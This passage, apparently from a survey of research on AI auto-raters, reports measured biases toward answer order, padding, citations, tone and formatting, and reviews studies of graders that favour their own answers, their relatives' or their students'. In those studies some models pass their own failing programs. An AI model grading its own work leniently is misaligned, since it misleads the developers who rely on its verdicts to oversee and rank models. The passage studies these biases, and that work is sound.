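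In their rerun of CALM, Lukassen and colleagues corrected two weaknesses in its design. CALM's data always shows the better answer first, so a grader that favours the first answer looks accurate instead of biased. The rerun put the better answer first in only half of the items. CALM also pads only the worse answer. This catches a grader that rewards padding, but one that punishes padding looks perfectly robust, because padding the worse answer strengthens its preference for the better one. The rerun therefore added padding and citations to each answer in turn.

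The table gives the number of changed verdicts per 100 in excess of chance. For fallacy oversight, it gives the share of broken answers that the grader overlooked, also corrected for chance.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five language models of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
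| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Famous model name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Note about pasta | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
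| Note about identity | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Broken reasoning overlooked | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |

Position bias, the most famous of these biases, has almost disappeared from the newer language models. Swapping the order of the answers changes at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same comparison does, compared with 37 more for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o. None of the five newer models meets the threshold for a bias. Some of them still change many verdicts after a swap. Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15 in 100, but it also changed about 9 in 100 on a plain repeat, so counting only the changes after a swap would overstate its bias.

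GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but the 2026 models penalize them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy in picking the better answer fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded, and rose to 95% when the better answer was padded. Among the 2026 models, padding the better answer lowered the median model's accuracy from 97% to 85% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 94% to 75%. CALM's original design would have missed this penalty.

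The pattern is similar for citations. CALM's graders tended to favor answers with citations, and GPT-3.5 Turbo still does, but GPT-4o and all five newer models are biased against them. The median 2026 model chose the better answer 67% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 89% when the worse answer had one and 31% when the better answer did. The citation lowered an answer's chances whether the answer was better or worse, so the rise to 89% doesn't show good judgment.

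The graders may not have been wrong to react, since all of the citations were invented and some were absurd. One answer to a question about the life of a bird included a long quotation on personal growth, attributed to Nelson Mandela. A careful human grader might well mark that answer down. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could show whether graders penalize those too.

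### Is the reaction to tone a bias?

Emotional tone had the largest effect. The median 2026 language model's accuracy fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer had an emotional tone, but was 99% when the worse answer had one instead. Cheerfulness did the least harm, with the median model keeping 56% of its verdicts when the better answer turned cheerful, compared with 20% to 25% when it turned angry, fearful or sad.

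Lukassen and colleagues warn that the rewrites may change more than the tone. In the maths and science problems, both answers are correct, and the better one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. If GPT-4 Turbo rewrites it as an angry rant of the same length, insults may replace some of the explanation, and the result could actually be worse than the rambling answer. Changing the verdict would then be correct, but the test would count it as bias.

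An excess of 29 to 38 therefore probably overstates the bias towards tone alone. Some rewrites changed almost every grader's verdict and others changed almost none, which fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the graders may all mark down certain phrasings that people would not mind. To settle the matter, people would have to compare the rewritten answers, and neither CALM's released data nor the rerun includes such comparisons.

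Casu and colleagues found the same two weak spots in six other graders in November 2026. Three of the six were diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing it word by word. Averaged over the six graders, 72% of verdicts stayed the same after an emotional rewrite and 71% after a citation was added, compared with at least 82% for every other cue. When a verdict changed, it moved against the altered answer 97% of the time for emotional rewrites and 89% of the time for citations.

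These results confirm that the reaction is widespread, but they don't show whether it is fair, because Casu and colleagues used CALM's own rewrites. Most of the citations in that data also seem to belong to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up. Lukassen and colleagues noticed this and generated new citations for their rerun. Some of the graders in the November study may simply have been responding to a source that had nothing to do with the answer.

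### Typed decision models bring old biases back

Typed decision models are more sensitive to order than the language models of 2026. All eight have a position bias, even though their prompts also told them to ignore the order. Several also shift their verdicts toward the answer that the prompt claims most people prefer. When that answer is the worse one, Qwen3.8-27B changes 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the two typed decision models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef, change 26 and 27.

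Lukassen and colleagues could not determine whether the extra training, the different form of the request or the missing explanation causes this. The missing explanation seems a plausible cause. In one comparison, the prompt included a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy" before it chose the better one. A model that returns only two probabilities cannot write such an objection. But the study did not test language models that gave no explanation, so this remains a guess.

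These models also show why the plain repeat is necessary. Six of the eight gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when asked one of the 439 preference questions again. The median typed decision model looks steadier than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when judged by the robustness rate alone, but in only three when judged by the excess.

The models changed their verdicts more often when they had given them a lower probability. Leaving aside tone and citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts changed when the original probability was below 0.6, compared with 3% when it was above 0.9. An emotional tone or a citation on the better answer could overturn even confident verdicts. For order, tone, citations on the worse answer and claimed majorities, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts, but its verdict stayed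 the same. These shifts don't affect which answer wins, but they matter if the probability itself is used as a score.

### Formatting

CALM does not test for formatting bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured it in five models from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers with the same content, so that the correct verdict was a tie. One answer in each pair was plain prose, and the other used markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. A grader that chose the formatted answer 86% of the time, the plain one 10% and a tie otherwise would score +0.76. Random errors that favour both sides equally cancel out in the subtraction, so this measure does not need a plain repeat.

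Soumik measured the effect of length in the same way, using answers that another model had expanded to almost three times their original length without adding facts.

| Grader | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

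Formatting was the strongest of these preferences in every model except Llama, where length was slightly stronger. If two chatbots gave equally good answers but only one often used bullet points, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank that one clearly higher. Some models favored longer answers and others shorter ones, so a length correction that helps one grader could make another worse.

### JudgeBiasBench

JudgeBiasBench covers more graders than the other studies do, and seven of them are reward models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues built it in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026) from pairs of answers that people had already compared. For stylistic cues, a model rewrote both answers, adding the cue to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A stronger model then checked the rewritten pairs, and the team kept only those in which the better answer still seemed better. This filter addresses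 the problem with CALM's emotional rewrites, but it relies on another auto-rater.

The benchmark also covers twelve biases, but it adds some, such as an assertive tone, flattery of the user and needless detail, and leaves out fallacy oversight. Zhou and colleagues reserve the word bias for a reaction to something irrelevant to the task. They argue that a grader that misses bad reasoning has made an error of judgment, because it lacks knowledge or skill. The distinction is useful because a more capable grader may fix an error of judgment without fixing a bias.

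The measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. Across all the tests, it ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a fine-tuned grader. The rate was 11.4% for the two best reward models. Length, order and formatting remained the most persistent problems. Lengthening the worse answer overturned 30.5% of the correct verdicts of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Formatting had the largest effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, overturning 22.1% of its correct verdicts.

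A grader could be accurate and still be swayed by these cues. Two reward models each chose the better answer about 83% of the time on the original pairs. After the changes, one lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%. A team choosing between them only by agreement with people would have had no reason to prefer the more resistant one.

This measure lacks a control in which the same prompt is rerun unchanged, and it leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. Across 4,504 verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts. Much of its 10.2% may therefore be due to chance, or to cues that pushed it towards the better answer. This objection hardly applies to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which changed 1,087 verdicts for the worse and 118 for the better.

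### Why the studies seem to disagree

Emotional tone is the strongest cue in the rerun of CALM but one of the weakest in JudgeBiasBench, where it overturned only 5.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. The main reason is probably that JudgeBiasBench adds emotion only to the worse answer. In the rerun, nearly all of the damage came from adding emotion to the better answer. Both results would make sense if auto-raters gave emotional answers lower grades. The same explanation fits citations, which overturned only 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench.

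Two tests of order disagree about GPT-4o, but they measured different things. The rerun found an excess of 21 for GPT-4o, while Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five of his graders, including GPT-4o. The rerun used two different answers and asked for a winner, whereas Soumik used two identical answers and allowed a tie. Soumik's test is very easy. Zheng and colleagues found that even the graders of 2023 always declared a tie between identical answers. Soumik's result shows that GPT-4o can recognise two copies of the same text, but it is little evidence of how order affects a real comparison.

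The studies of length differ in both the graders they test and the text they add. The newest models in Soumik's study and JudgeBiasBench date from 2025, while the models that most clearly penalize padding date from 2026. CALM's padding also repeats the answer, while Soumik's longer answers elaborate on it, and a grader could reasonably reward elaboration and penalize repetition. Results for individual models are fairly consistent across the studies. GPT-4o is close to neutral in both Soumik's test and the rerun, and Claude Sonnet prefers the shorter answer in both, though the two tests used different versions of it.

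The studies also test for social-identity bias differently. JudgeBiasBench puts a sentence such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer. In its test for race, 55.0% of one reward model's correct verdicts changed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models are especially vulnerable to such biases. But an irrelevant opening sentence might lower an answer's score whatever its subject. Lukassen and colleagues checked this with a note that one assistant was a software engineer. Notes about race, religion, sex and other identities changed no more verdicts than that one did. Lukassen and colleagues did not test reward models, and they caution that their result does not show that graders are fair, because in real text a person's identity shows in names, dialect and topic.

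None of these studies measured how formatting affects the grades given by a language model from 2026. Order has lost most of its influence on the newest models, but we don't know whether the same is true of bullet points.

### Typos and informal spelling

Text from real users contains misspellings, slang and missing punctuation, which most benchmarks leave out. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how such flaws affect auto-raters that look for stereotypes. Each of its 3,822 items describes two people and asks a loaded question, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. The auto-rater decides whether a model's response points to one of the two people or to neither.

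When about 30% of the words had typos, which the study describes as close to real messages, Gemma 4 12B changed 1.2% of its verdicts, GPT-5.4 changed 1.7%, Qwen3 8B changed 4.0% and Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7%. The three smaller models ran without random sampling, so chance should not explain their changes, though it might explain some of GPT-5.4's.

The fragile graders erred mostly toward naming a person. Llama changed its verdict from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times, and from a person to "neither" only twice. The counts were 112 and 20 for Qwen3, and a nearly even 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a grader has to understand the whole response to conclude that it takes no side, while a single legible fragment can be enough to point to a person. A company that used a fragile grader to count stereotypes in user posts would find too many, especially in the messiest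 posts. The study did not check with human readers that the typos left the meaning intact, but at this level most of the responses should still be easy to read.

### When is a preference for length or formatting fair?

A longer answer is often better because it covers more, and headings can make a long answer easier to use. A grader's preference for length or headings is a bias only when it exceeds what they add to the quality the grade should measure. Bullet points in a discharge summary should have no effect on a grade for listing the right drugs, but they are part of the answer's quality if the grade is for whether a patient can find the dose quickly.

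One way to separate the two is to compare cases where length helps with cases where it doesn't. Besides the expanded answers, Soumik prepared 25 pairs in which he cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, so that the longer version was better. All five graders chose the complete version between 88% and 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was among them, yet it slightly preferred the shorter answer when the extra length was filler, roughly as a good editor would. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the longer answer in both cases, so its grades rise with length whether or not the added text is useful.

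Two people compared 30 of Soumik's pairs and chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five auto-raters chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. If these two people are typical, a grader meant to predict readers' preferences should favour formatting slightly, and only the part above 57% is bias. Two readers and 30 pairs are too few to estimate that figure precisely, but unusual readers are unlikely to explain the 40-point gap for the most extreme graders.

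By the same standard, some results from the rerun of CALM look less worrying. Its padding consists of redundant phrases, which many readers would agree make an answer worse. But the graders were instructed to ignore length, so a grader that marks down a padded answer for its length alone has disobeyed its instructions, even if readers share its preference. The instructions didn't mention tone, and they listed helpfulness among the qualities to reward, so a grader that preferred a calm but rambling explanation to an angry one may have been following them.

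## Do auto-raters favour their own answers?

Many teams use the same model, or two models from the same developer, to write answers and to grade them. If the grader favours its own answers, the rankings will be biased in the same way. Self-preference means grading one's own answers higher than their quality warrants. This is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. An ordinary perturbation test is little help because you can't change who wrote an answer without changing the text.

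### Earned and unearned preference

Suppose a model compares its own answers to 100 questions with a rival's, and exactly one answer in each pair is right.

| | Grader picks its own | Grader picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| The rival's answer is right | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The model picks its own answer 73 times, and 57 of those choices are correct. Its answer should win 60 times, so the model overstates its own win rate by 13 points. This is the difference between the 16 times it wrongly picks its own answer and the 3 times it wrongly picks the rival's.

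The 16 unearned wins are worrying because they mean the grader picks its own answer in 40% of the 40 cases where that answer is wrong. Even this may not be favouritism, since a model that could not answer those questions correctly would probably struggle to judge anyone's answers to them.

### Win rates and self-recognition

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates chatbots received from auto-raters and from human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team concluded that it could not tell from its data whether auto-raters prefer their own answers.

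Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. The researchers showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

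This design can reveal bias without ground truth. Suppose models A and B judge the same pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair written by A and the other by B. If they agreed about quality, the rates at which they prefer their own summaries would add up to 100%. If A prefers its own 70% of the time and B prefers its own 50% of the time, the total is 120%, so at least one of them overrates its own summaries. The totals in the study exceeded 100%.

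To test whether recognition was the cause, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. When the team swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each preferred the summary labelled as their own on one collection of articles, but the labels made no clear difference on the other. The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the self-preference could be because the models' own summaries were better.

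### Gold judgments and known answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, estimated what each answer deserved from the majority vote of three other models, which they call gold judgments. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = win rate the grader gives itself − win rate the gold judgments give it

For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B. That was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave it, but lower than the 54.5% it got from the gold judgments. Its DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, so if anything it underrated its own answers. The gold judgments are approximate, and agreed with human judgments on 74% of the 100 pairs that people also compared.

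The smallest Qwen2.5 model had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1, so the paper recommends larger graders. But a weak grader can get a high score without favouring itself. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it chooses at random, it picks them 50% of the time, which gives a DBG score of 50 − 8 = 42 points.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with known answers, so they didn't need gold judgments. Strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct. But in the rarer cases where its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its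 own 86% of the time. Stronger models tended to choose their own answer in such cases more often than weaker ones did.

### The matched baseline

A model that has made a mistake may find the same sort of mistake convincing whoever makes it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by changing the author of the wrong answer. In the example above, the grader picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time. Now replace that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and leave the rival's right answer in place. If the grader picks the substitute 35% of the time, self-preference can account for only the remaining 5 points:

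excess = rate of picking its own wrong answer − rate of picking another model's wrong answer

The team reran four earlier studies with this baseline, a total of 37,448 comparisons, and it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The average reduction on MATH500 was 98.76%, but this is an unweighted average of eleven percentages, seven of which are above 100% because those models chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own. These seven raise the average and obscure the self-preference that remained in other models. In the rerun, which averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, still 20.0 points above the baseline, although this result comes from only 20 questions.

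The evidence of self-preference was much clearer on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, where seven of the eleven models kept a statistically significant excess of 2.8 to 23.3 points. In the rerun of the news summaries, by contrast, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries about 20 points more often than their own inferior ones. This result weakens the best-known evidence for self-preference, though it depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

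The baseline also explains why larger models had lower DBG scores. Roytburg and colleagues reused the open-ended questions and answers from *Beyond the Surface*, with these results for the Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
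| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

When its own answer is the worse one, the smallest model still picks it half of the time, which is no better than chance, and it picks others' worse answers just as often. The largest model is a better grader overall and makes fewer than half as many of these errors, but it still favours its own answers, since about half of the errors it does make are specific to them.

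The correction may go too far when a substitute answer comes from a model related to the grader, because it then also removes any favour the grader shows towards its own model family. None of the graders in the study is newer than 2025.

### Precise criteria do not remove it

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked whether models favour their own answers less when they grade against yes-or-no criteria than when they make an overall choice. Twelve models from 2025 wrote programs for 177 problems, then graded all the programs by predicting whether each would pass each test. The researchers ran the tests to determine the correct grades.

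GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these, or 38%, as passed. It made the same error on only 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed. The first rate is 20 times the second, by far the largest ratio for any grader in the study. GPT-5 was still the most accurate grader overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 30% of its own failures and 17% of unrelated models', while the largest Qwen3 model passed a slightly smaller share of its own failures than of unrelated models'.

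One reason may be that a strong model's mistakes are subtler and harder for any grader to catch. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve graders had judged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both programs had failed, and found ratios between 5 and 12.

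That rules out differences in the difficulty of the tests, but two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program and misreads it the same way when it grades that program, it will pass the faulty program without favouritism. This harms a ranking just as much, because GPT-5 still receives credit for work that fails.

Self-preference was weaker on simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve graders favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench, the test of medical replies, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 after correction for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, gave itself 10.9 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. These bonuses are less certain than the results on code because the reference was a majority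 vote of five models, but a difference of four points could easily change the order of the leading models.

### Does capability reduce self-preference?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 everyday questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by others, seeing each pair in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of the pairs. As a baseline, the same model compared pairs of equally good answers by others, with one answer in each pair designated in advance as the target. It chose the target in both orders 43.4% of the time. The difference, 30.7 percentage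 points, is its self-preference.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the other answer most strongly, at −22.9 points. Seven of the 20 often failed to pick the better of two clearly unequal answers. Among the other thirteen, six favoured their own answers, four favoured the other answer and three were roughly neutral.

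The paper says that its baseline removes general preferences for style, but this seems doubtful. The formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. A preference for short answers therefore cancels out of the baseline, which is just half the share of pairs on which the grader gives a consistent verdict. A model that both likes and writes short answers will still seem to favour itself. The figures are best read as a preference for answers like the grader's own.

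Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Results with the matched baseline support the claim that greater capability doesn't remove self-preference, and even suggest that self-preference grows with model size. On MMLU, the excess for Llama models rose from −12.6 points at 3 billion parameters to 23.3 for the newest 70-billion version. In the 20-model study, however, self-preference fell as Llama models got larger, from −0.1 points at 3 billion to −6.0 at 8 billion and −15.1 at 70 billion. The two studies cover different situations, as one uses answers that are worse than the alternative and the other uses answers of equal quality. A team therefore can't assume that a stronger grader will be fairer to other models' answers, but the evidence that it will be less fair is limited to older models and particular tasks.

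### Eight models from 2026

The best evidence on recent models comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The study keeps the answer fixed and changes the grader:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote the answer

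Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means a model favours itself. The average ranks in the table follow from the win rates and overall ranks in the paper.

| Model | Rank it gives itself | Rank from the other seven | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
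| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but this was mostly deserved, because the other models also ranked it best overall. Qwen3.8 27B ranked itself near the bottom, only slightly higher than the other models ranked it. Raw win rates would have made Opus look the most inclined to favour itself and Qwen the least.

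Opus's self-preference score could hardly exceed 1.0, though, because the other models already ranked it second on average. Its score of 0.97 is therefore almost the highest it could get, and does not show that Opus is fairer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Physicians had not finished grading the answers, so some models may have ranked their own answers correctly. They cannot all have done so, because the true ranks of eight answers add up to 36, and the ranks the models gave their own answers add up to only about 27. Whatever the true order, the models ranked their own answers about one place too high on average.

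A model's scores may not reveal this preference. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other models gave them. It still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition, presumably because it scored the other models' answers harshly too. The preference also appeared in simulated consultations with patients, where it averaged between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

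### Relatives and students

A grader can also favour models related to it. In the medical study, models ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, but this figure includes each model's own answers. Pombal and colleagues left out the grader's own work to measure favouritism towards relatives separately. GPT-5 overlooked failed tests by its open-weight relative, gpt-oss-120b, about 12 times as often as failures by unrelated models. The larger Gemma 3 models showed almost no such bias on the same programs. Graders that look at images as well as text can also favour relatives. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), the grader did so in nine of twelve pairings among Qwen-based models.

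Gpt-oss-120b was about 9 times as likely to overlook GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, but only 6 times as likely to overlook its own. Self-preference alone would not make it miss GPT-5's failures more often than its own. The result fits the idea that GPT-5's mistakes are hard to see, at least for models that resemble it.

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a larger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that the larger model then tends to favour its student when grading. They trained copies of Mistral 7B on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and had the three larger models compare the students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's leakage is 20% because its figure is 20%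 higher than that average. The score for a pair of graders is the average of their two leakages.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last figure does not prove that GPT-4o and Llama were neutral. Two graders with the same preferences will agree about both students, so the score will be close to zero even if those preferences unfairly favour one student.

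The effect faded with distance, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between the grader and the source of the training data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The source is itself a student of the grader | 19.3–22.3% |
| The same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| The same developer but an older series | 2.8% |

Vicuna is one of these students, and its high grades from GPT-4 helped make the case for auto-raters. Li and colleagues found that a public leaderboard graded by GPT-4 ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did. Three models is a small sample, and a shift of that size could not explain Vicuna's large lead over LLaMA. But developers seldom disclose their training data, so a team often can't tell whether its grader helped train one of the models being compared.

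### Machine text over human text

Some graders prefer text by any model to text by people. In the study of news summaries, all three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), in which auto-raters favoured machine-written medical answers over human ones. Length and wording seemed to matter more than whether the grader could tell who had written the answer, and long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions.

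Neither result shows that the human text was better, so some of the preference for machine text may reflect its quality. A bias toward machine text would do the most harm where a model decides whether its own draft can replace a person's.

### Familiarity, recognition or shared mistakes?

A grader may favour text that resembles what it would have written. Researchers measure this familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the words. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should vanish between texts of equal perplexity. Pombal and colleagues tested this with nine open models. Even among the programs most predictable to each grader, the grader passed its own failing programs 1.48 times as often as those from unrelated models. On medical replies the ratio was only 1.03, so familiarity could account for nearly all of the average effect there.

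Style clearly contributes to auto-raters' preference for their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points after another model rewrote both answers in the same lively style. Li and colleagues cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0% by removing differences in style.

The evidence that graders favour their own answers because they recognise them is mixed. When the nine open models claimed their own failing programs as theirs, they passed them 1.88 times as often as failing programs from unrelated models, compared with 0.72 times when they did not recognise them. But a grader might claim a program because it looks correct. Graders also favoured their students' answers, though they could not reliably recognise them. When Ansari and colleagues told the eight medical graders each answer's author, self-preference fell slightly, from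 1.24 to 1.15 places, whereas it should have risen if recognition were the main cause.

On tasks with right answers, shared mistakes best explain the apparent bias, most of which disappeared once graders saw other models' errors. The effect of program length supports this explanation. Graders were no more lenient with the shortest quarter of their own programs than with unrelated ones, but passed failures in the longest quarter 5.3 times as often, and a repeated misunderstanding is harder to spot in a long program. However, shared mistakes do not explain everything. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the grader's, and found similar though less precise results. Some graders therefore seem to prefer their own explanation on MMLU even when another model reaches the same wrong conclusion.

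A grader's later training may also affect which answers it prefers. *Beyond the Surface* found self-preference in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, and assistant training did not generally make it worse. Training two models on the same data reduced the bias in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's harshness towards its own answers could come from training that discourages self-praise, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. This harshness is not consistent, since the model was almost twice as lenient with its own failed programs as with those of unrelated models.

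Which remedies can work depends on why a grader favours its own answers. Hiding which model wrote each answer does very little. Rewriting answers in a common style can reduce a bias towards familiar text, and researchers have also tried to suppress self-preference by steering a model's internal activations. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models by having them choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. None of these methods will help a grader notice a mistake that it would make itself. That requires a grader that makes different mistakes, and even models from different families make some of the same ones.

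## Can an auto-rater grade work it could not do itself?

A grader often misses mistakes that it would make itself. This matters more as models improve, because developers increasingly need to grade work that few models can do. Opinions differ on how serious the problem is.

One view is that a weak model might be good enough to grade a strong one, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing it. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation takes a moment, while finding them can take years. Another view is that a grader that doesn't know the answer has little to go on except how the text reads. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compare such a grader to a student who has to mark an exam question they couldn't answer, without the answer key.

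An auto-rater can grade work it could not do itself on some tasks but not on others. Checking is easier when the prompt contains what the verdict depends on, such as a visible bug, a source passage or a reference answer. When the grader has to work out the answer, its accuracy depends heavily on whether it can solve the problem.

### GPT-4 and ten maths questions

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions. They presented each pair in both orders, making 20 comparisons, and counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary grading prompt, 6 times when the prompt told it to reason first, and 3 times when it was given a reference solution.

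Ten questions is a very small sample, but the failures are striking because GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately. The likely reason is that a model grading a solution already has someone else's steps in its prompt and tends to follow them, whereas a model solving the problem writes its own.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) describe two ways a grader can pass a flawed proof in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, grade proofs of olympiad problems without a reference. One proof combined inequalities invalidly, and the grader repeated the step and approved it. Another proof left out some cases, and the grader supplied the missing argument, then passed the proof as if the argument had been there. Both failures were common in all the models they examined.

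Such failures don't always mean that the model lacks the ability. Naik and colleagues found twelve specialised prompts that together led GPT-OSS-120B to almost all of 140 known errors. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and then fail it if the repair was more than trivial, which uses the model's habit of filling gaps. But finding an error with at least one of twelve prompts is much easier than grading reliably, and one of the prompts also rejected 37% of the correct proofs.

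### When the grader does not know the answer

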